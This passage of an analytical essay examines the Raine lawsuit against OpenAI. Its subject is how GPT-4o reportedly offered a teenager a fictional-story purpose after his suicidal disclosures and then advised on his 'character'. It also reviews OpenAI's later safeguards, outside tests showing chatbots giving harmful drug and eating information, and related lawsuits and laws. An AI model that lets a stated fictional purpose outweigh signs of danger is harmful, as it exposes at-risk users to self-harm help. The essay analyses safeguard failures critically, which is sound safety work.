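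All of these are the company's own tests, judged by its own policies. Independent evaluations of chatbots in mental-health conversations also tend to rely on small sets of simulated exchanges, and it is mostly unknown how closely these resemble real use. The closest outside evidence to this case is the 2025 Northeastern University study, which concerns what a user says more than how long the conversation has lasted.

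### Failures that take only a few messages

The family's lawyers use OpenAI's admission against it, but they don't accept weakened safeguards as the main explanation for Adam's death. Edelson PC writes that his death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and blames deliberate design choices, including the changes to OpenAI's written rules, rather than a technical fault.

They also point to early exchanges in which ChatGPT gave no warning. In late autumn 2024, when Adam first wrote about loneliness and loss, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and did not suggest seeing a mental health professional. His message did not mention suicide, so this reply is weak evidence that a suicide safeguard failed. But in the same period, according to Edelson PC, he told ChatGPT that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and it replied that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. If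 the excerpt is complete, the safeguard was already failing months before the final conversations.

The exchange of 21 March 2025 was also short, with only a few messages between ChatGPT's offer of help with writing and its advice about the character. The complaint doesn't say how much conversation came before the offer, so degradation may have contributed, though the mechanism can work without it.

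Length could still make this failure more likely, because a longer conversation pushes a disclosure further back and gives the user more chances to learn which purposes the model accepts. But a model that passed every test of long conversations could still suggest a harmless purpose in its second reply and accept it in its third. A test would catch this only if the simulated user took up whatever purpose the model offered and the testers recorded the offer itself. The offer breaks no rule on its own, so a test that looks only for disallowed content would count it as a safe reply.

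## What has changed since, and does it address this failure?

Since the suit, OpenAI has made one change that deals directly with fictional framing, and it covers only users under 18. ChatGPT is now meant to withhold information about suicide methods from them even when they say it is for a story. If GPT-4o had followed that rule on 21 March 2025, Adam's remark that he was building a character would have made no difference. The other changes concern which model replies to someone in distress, whom OpenAI alerts, and how it works out a user's age.

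### Fiction for adults and for teenagers

On 16 September, three weeks after the suit, Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT by default should not give instructions for suicide, but should help an adult who wants help with a story that depicts one. He added that OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, "even in a creative writing setting".

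OpenAI evidently didn't mean the rule for teenagers literally, since in the next sentence Altman promised that the company would try to contact a suicidal teenager's parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Taken literally, the rule would go too far, because a model that could not discuss suicide could not respond to a teenager who confided suicidal thoughts.

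The written rules are now more careful. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users under 18 on 18 December, after the American Psychological Association had reviewed an early draft. The principles call for stronger safeguards in risky conversations, safer alternatives to what the teenager asked for, and encouragement to seek support offline. If the risk is imminent, the model should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

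According to CDO Magazine, OpenAI stressed that its limits for teenagers hold even for prompts framed as "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". For teenagers, this adds the warning that OpenAI left out of its February 2025 rules on self-harm. It also removes the reason for GPT-4o's offer, because there is no point in asking a teenager whether a request is for a story if the answer will be the same either way.

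The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to interpret a user's intent. On 21 March, that guidance would have favoured interpreting the character in light of what Adam had already disclosed.

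The guidance could also lead a model to accept a user's innocent explanation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the previous one and notes that context should not override the details of a request. A stated purpose is arguably one of those details. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A recent innocent explanation that conflicts with an older disclosure is a difficult case. Under the February 2025 text, models were already supposed to consider a user's history, and GPT-4o answered anyway, so better wording may not be enough.

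### Working out who is a teenager

The stricter rules protect a teenager only if OpenAI's systems treat them as a teenager. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and it was in the early stages of introducing it that December. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026) says that users who give an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, automatically get a separate version with stronger protections.

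Adam would probably have been among them, since his parents' lawyers say that ChatGPT's memory had stored his age, but another teenager might not be. If the system confidently mistook 5% of teenagers for adults (an invented figure), 50,000 in every million would get the adult rules and might get around the safeguards by claiming to be writing fiction, as Adam did. When the system is unsure, OpenAI applies the teenage rules and lets adults verify their age, in some cases with an identity document. This misses fewer teenagers but puts more adults under restrictions meant for children. Altman called the request for ID "a privacy compromise for adults" that was worth making.

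Teenagers can also use OpenAI models through other companies' apps. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers* reports that OpenAI has released ready-made safety policies for such apps. The policies cover five categories, including dangerous activities and violent role play, but not self-harm.

### Stronger models and alerts

A week after the suit, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) to route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. OpenAI said that in its tests these models applied safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. By October 2025, it was using this routing, including for users who had chosen a different kind of model.

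In the disputed exchange, routing would have been most likely to help after Adam's second question. GPT-4o had resisted that question and provided crisis resources, so a router would have had signs of danger to act on. It could then have sent his next message, about the character, to a model better able to weigh the new explanation against those signs. But that message contained no sign of distress, so a router that scored it alone might have repeated the original mistake and left it with GPT-4o.

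A reasoning model also can't consider a disclosure that has been cut from the conversation. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI noted that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT shortens it and prioritizes the newest and most relevant parts.

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's. Once the accounts are linked, the age-appropriate rules are on by default, and parents can switch off memory and chat history. The system also notifies parents if it detects acute distress.

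Such an alert might have helped Adam more than any rule on fiction, because it doesn't depend on the purpose a user gives. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI's classifiers were flagging his messages from December 2024, so his parents could have learned of the danger months before the disputed exchange. But they would have needed a linked account, and the flags would have had to be serious enough to trigger a notification, which OpenAI sends only in limited high-risk situations and with limited detail. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, points out that parents still cannot read the conversations. That limit is useful because a teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop confiding or move to another chatbot.

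Switching off memory is less clearly protective. It might make a chatbot feel less like a confidant, but in March 2025 it would also have removed saved details that could have signaled risk to GPT-4o in a new chat. OpenAI's later safety summaries partly make up for that loss.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact to be notified when they may need support. Adam, at 16, would have been too young to use this feature. It could help an adult in a similar position, but only one who had someone to choose and had set it up in advance.

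### What outside testers found

On 8 October 2026, seven weeks after ChatGPT for Teens appeared, Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the group's extensive tests found failures in five key areas. The rating covers much more than fiction, but it is a good reason not to assume that the product behaves as OpenAI's written protections say it should. OpenAI has begun to publish its own test results for under-18 users, including on self-harm.

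In 2026, researchers at Northeastern University tested eight popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that protection also varies by subject. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* says that ChatGPT now has more safeguards for questions about suicide and self-harm, but that companies have extended such protection to almost no other mental health condition. Even when the researchers posed as a minor, the chatbots needed very little prompting to give detailed information about illicit drug doses, ways to avoid eating, and how to hide symptoms of postpartum depression from doctors.

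This pattern suggests that companies have strengthened safeguards one subject at a time. In the 2025 Northeastern study, chatbots let a stated purpose outweigh an earlier disclosure. A general fix for that weakness should also have improved their replies on eating disorders and drugs. But if the researchers got answers in 2026 without giving any false purpose, the weakness on those subjects is more basic than susceptibility to fictional framing, because the chatbots weren't refusing even without it.

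### Adults at risk

Several of the suits coordinated with *Raine* concern adults, who would get none of the protections for teenagers. Like Adam, an adult who discloses suicidal thoughts and later mentions a novel depends on the model to detect the conflict.

Altman's statement says that ChatGPT "by default" should not give instructions for suicide, "but" that it should help an adult with a story. This could mean that the model may give the instructions when they are part of a story, or that it should help with everything in the story except the instructions. If a model were trained on the first reading, anyone could claim the exception in one sentence. The second reading fits OpenAI's rules better. The October 2025 Model Spec uses self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a model can do by simply complying with a user, and puts such requests among those that may call for refusal.

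Critics object to giving adults a weaker rule. *A Bad Reason for ChatGPT to Talk About Suicide*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, attacks Altman's appeal to creative freedom. Elgan calls the teenage version an admission that OpenAI can make its chatbot less harmful and chooses not to do so for adults. The stricter version does show that OpenAI considers the restrictions workable, but that doesn't mean adults should have all of them, because some would also prevent serious writing about suicide.

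Writers have a much stronger interest in help with a character's state of mind, relatives' reactions or the realism of a hospital scene than in technical accuracy about methods. The World Health Organization already advises filmmakers not to depict the method of a suicide, so a chatbot that withheld it would place novelists under limits little stricter than those recommended to screenwriters. OpenAI has accepted limits without an age test on other subjects. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* new restrictions on information about weapons and past attacks, some of which apply "regardless of a user's age".

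A universal rule against method information would also be better for privacy than most of the alternatives, because refusing the information discloses nothing to anyone. Age checks, alerts and reviews all require OpenAI to learn or pass on something about the user, and a novelist might reasonably object if a draft chapter set off a message to a relative. Altman argues that conversations with AI deserve protection like that given to talks with a doctor or lawyer, although he allows for automated monitoring and possible human review when someone's life is in danger.

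### Ending the conversation or continuing it

In their complaint, the Raines ask the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about suicide methods, with no way for users to get around the refusal, and automatically end any conversation where such methods come up. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to withhold the instructions but stay supportive and direct the person to help.

There are clinical reasons for a chatbot to keep talking with people in distress. They may take an abrupt ending as rejection, and some will have told nobody else. If the chatbot stops replying just after a disclosure, they may learn that honesty ends the conversation, which would encourage them to claim a false purpose, such as writing fiction. Asking people directly about suicidal thoughts does not appear to plant the idea, so a chatbot need not avoid the subject.

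But a reply that keeps someone talking to a chatbot can also delay contact with a person who could help. OpenAI published the under-18 principles with a comment from Arthur C. Evans Jr., chief executive of the American Psychological Association. He said that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human interaction, and that trusted adults should thoroughly supervise and discuss their use. An open-ended private conversation about suicide is hard to reconcile with that advice.

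The strongest argument for ending the conversation is that each further reply could be harmful. Forcibly ending Adam's chat would have prevented further answers there, but he could have opened a new chat within seconds unless OpenAI had also restricted his account.

Most of this dispute disappears if the chatbot withholds the information but continues the conversation. On 21 March, GPT-4o could have declined to discuss methods for any purpose, asked Adam whether he was in danger, and encouraged him to involve someone he trusted. When he mentioned a character, it could have helped only with the character's feelings. A person at risk would then not have learned that they could change the answer by giving another reason for asking.

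For this to work, the refusal has to last. A model that reconsiders each time the user offers a new reason is still open to fictional framing. OpenAI could block method information for the rest of a conversation without ending the conversation, and use its safety summaries to keep the information blocked in later chats. This is compatible with the Raines' demand for refusals that users cannot circumvent, but not with their demand for automatic termination.

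### Companion chatbots in court and in law

*Raine* is also part of a wider dispute over companion chatbots, which are designed or used for friendship, emotional support or intimacy. Many of these use fiction. On Character.AI, for example, users talk to invented or imitated characters, so a safeguard has to detect real distress inside a story that the company itself provides.

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexualised relationship and failed to respond properly to his suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s that November. In January 2026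 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The settlement left no ruling on what a chatbot must do when signs that a user is in danger appear during a role play, and the 2025 decision gives the Raines only limited support.

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is more relevant to this failure. As enacted, it bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, so it arguably covers ChatGPT. People injured by a violation can sue.

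SB 243 has no exception for fiction, so an operator could not defend a harmful answer just by saying it was part of a story. But a broad reading of "suicide content" could discourage serious fiction. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued. Like OpenAI's count of its referrals to Adam, this number doesn't show what the chatbot wrote after each referral.

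The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's owner and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. Such an order is not an accusation of lawbreaking and does not require companies to change their chatbots. The inquiry could still obtain test records, which might show whether OpenAI had checked before Adam's death if fictional framing could get around its safeguards.

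Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The eight states also allege that ChatGPT has promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide, among other harms. They accuse OpenAI of encouraging dependency through flattery and imitated emotion, and of collecting children's data without getting proper consent or doing enough to identify which users are children.

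The last accusation complicates the remedy, because an age-prediction system has to analyse children's behaviour to identify them. The main charge covers fictional framing more easily, since the states point out in their complaints that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around. In *Raine*, the parents have to connect ChatGPT's answers to their son's death, but a state that sues over a misleading safety claim generally doesn't have to prove that it caused a particular death. Evidence that one sentence about a character could defeat a safeguard might therefore help the states even if a jury rejected the Raines' account of what caused their son's death.
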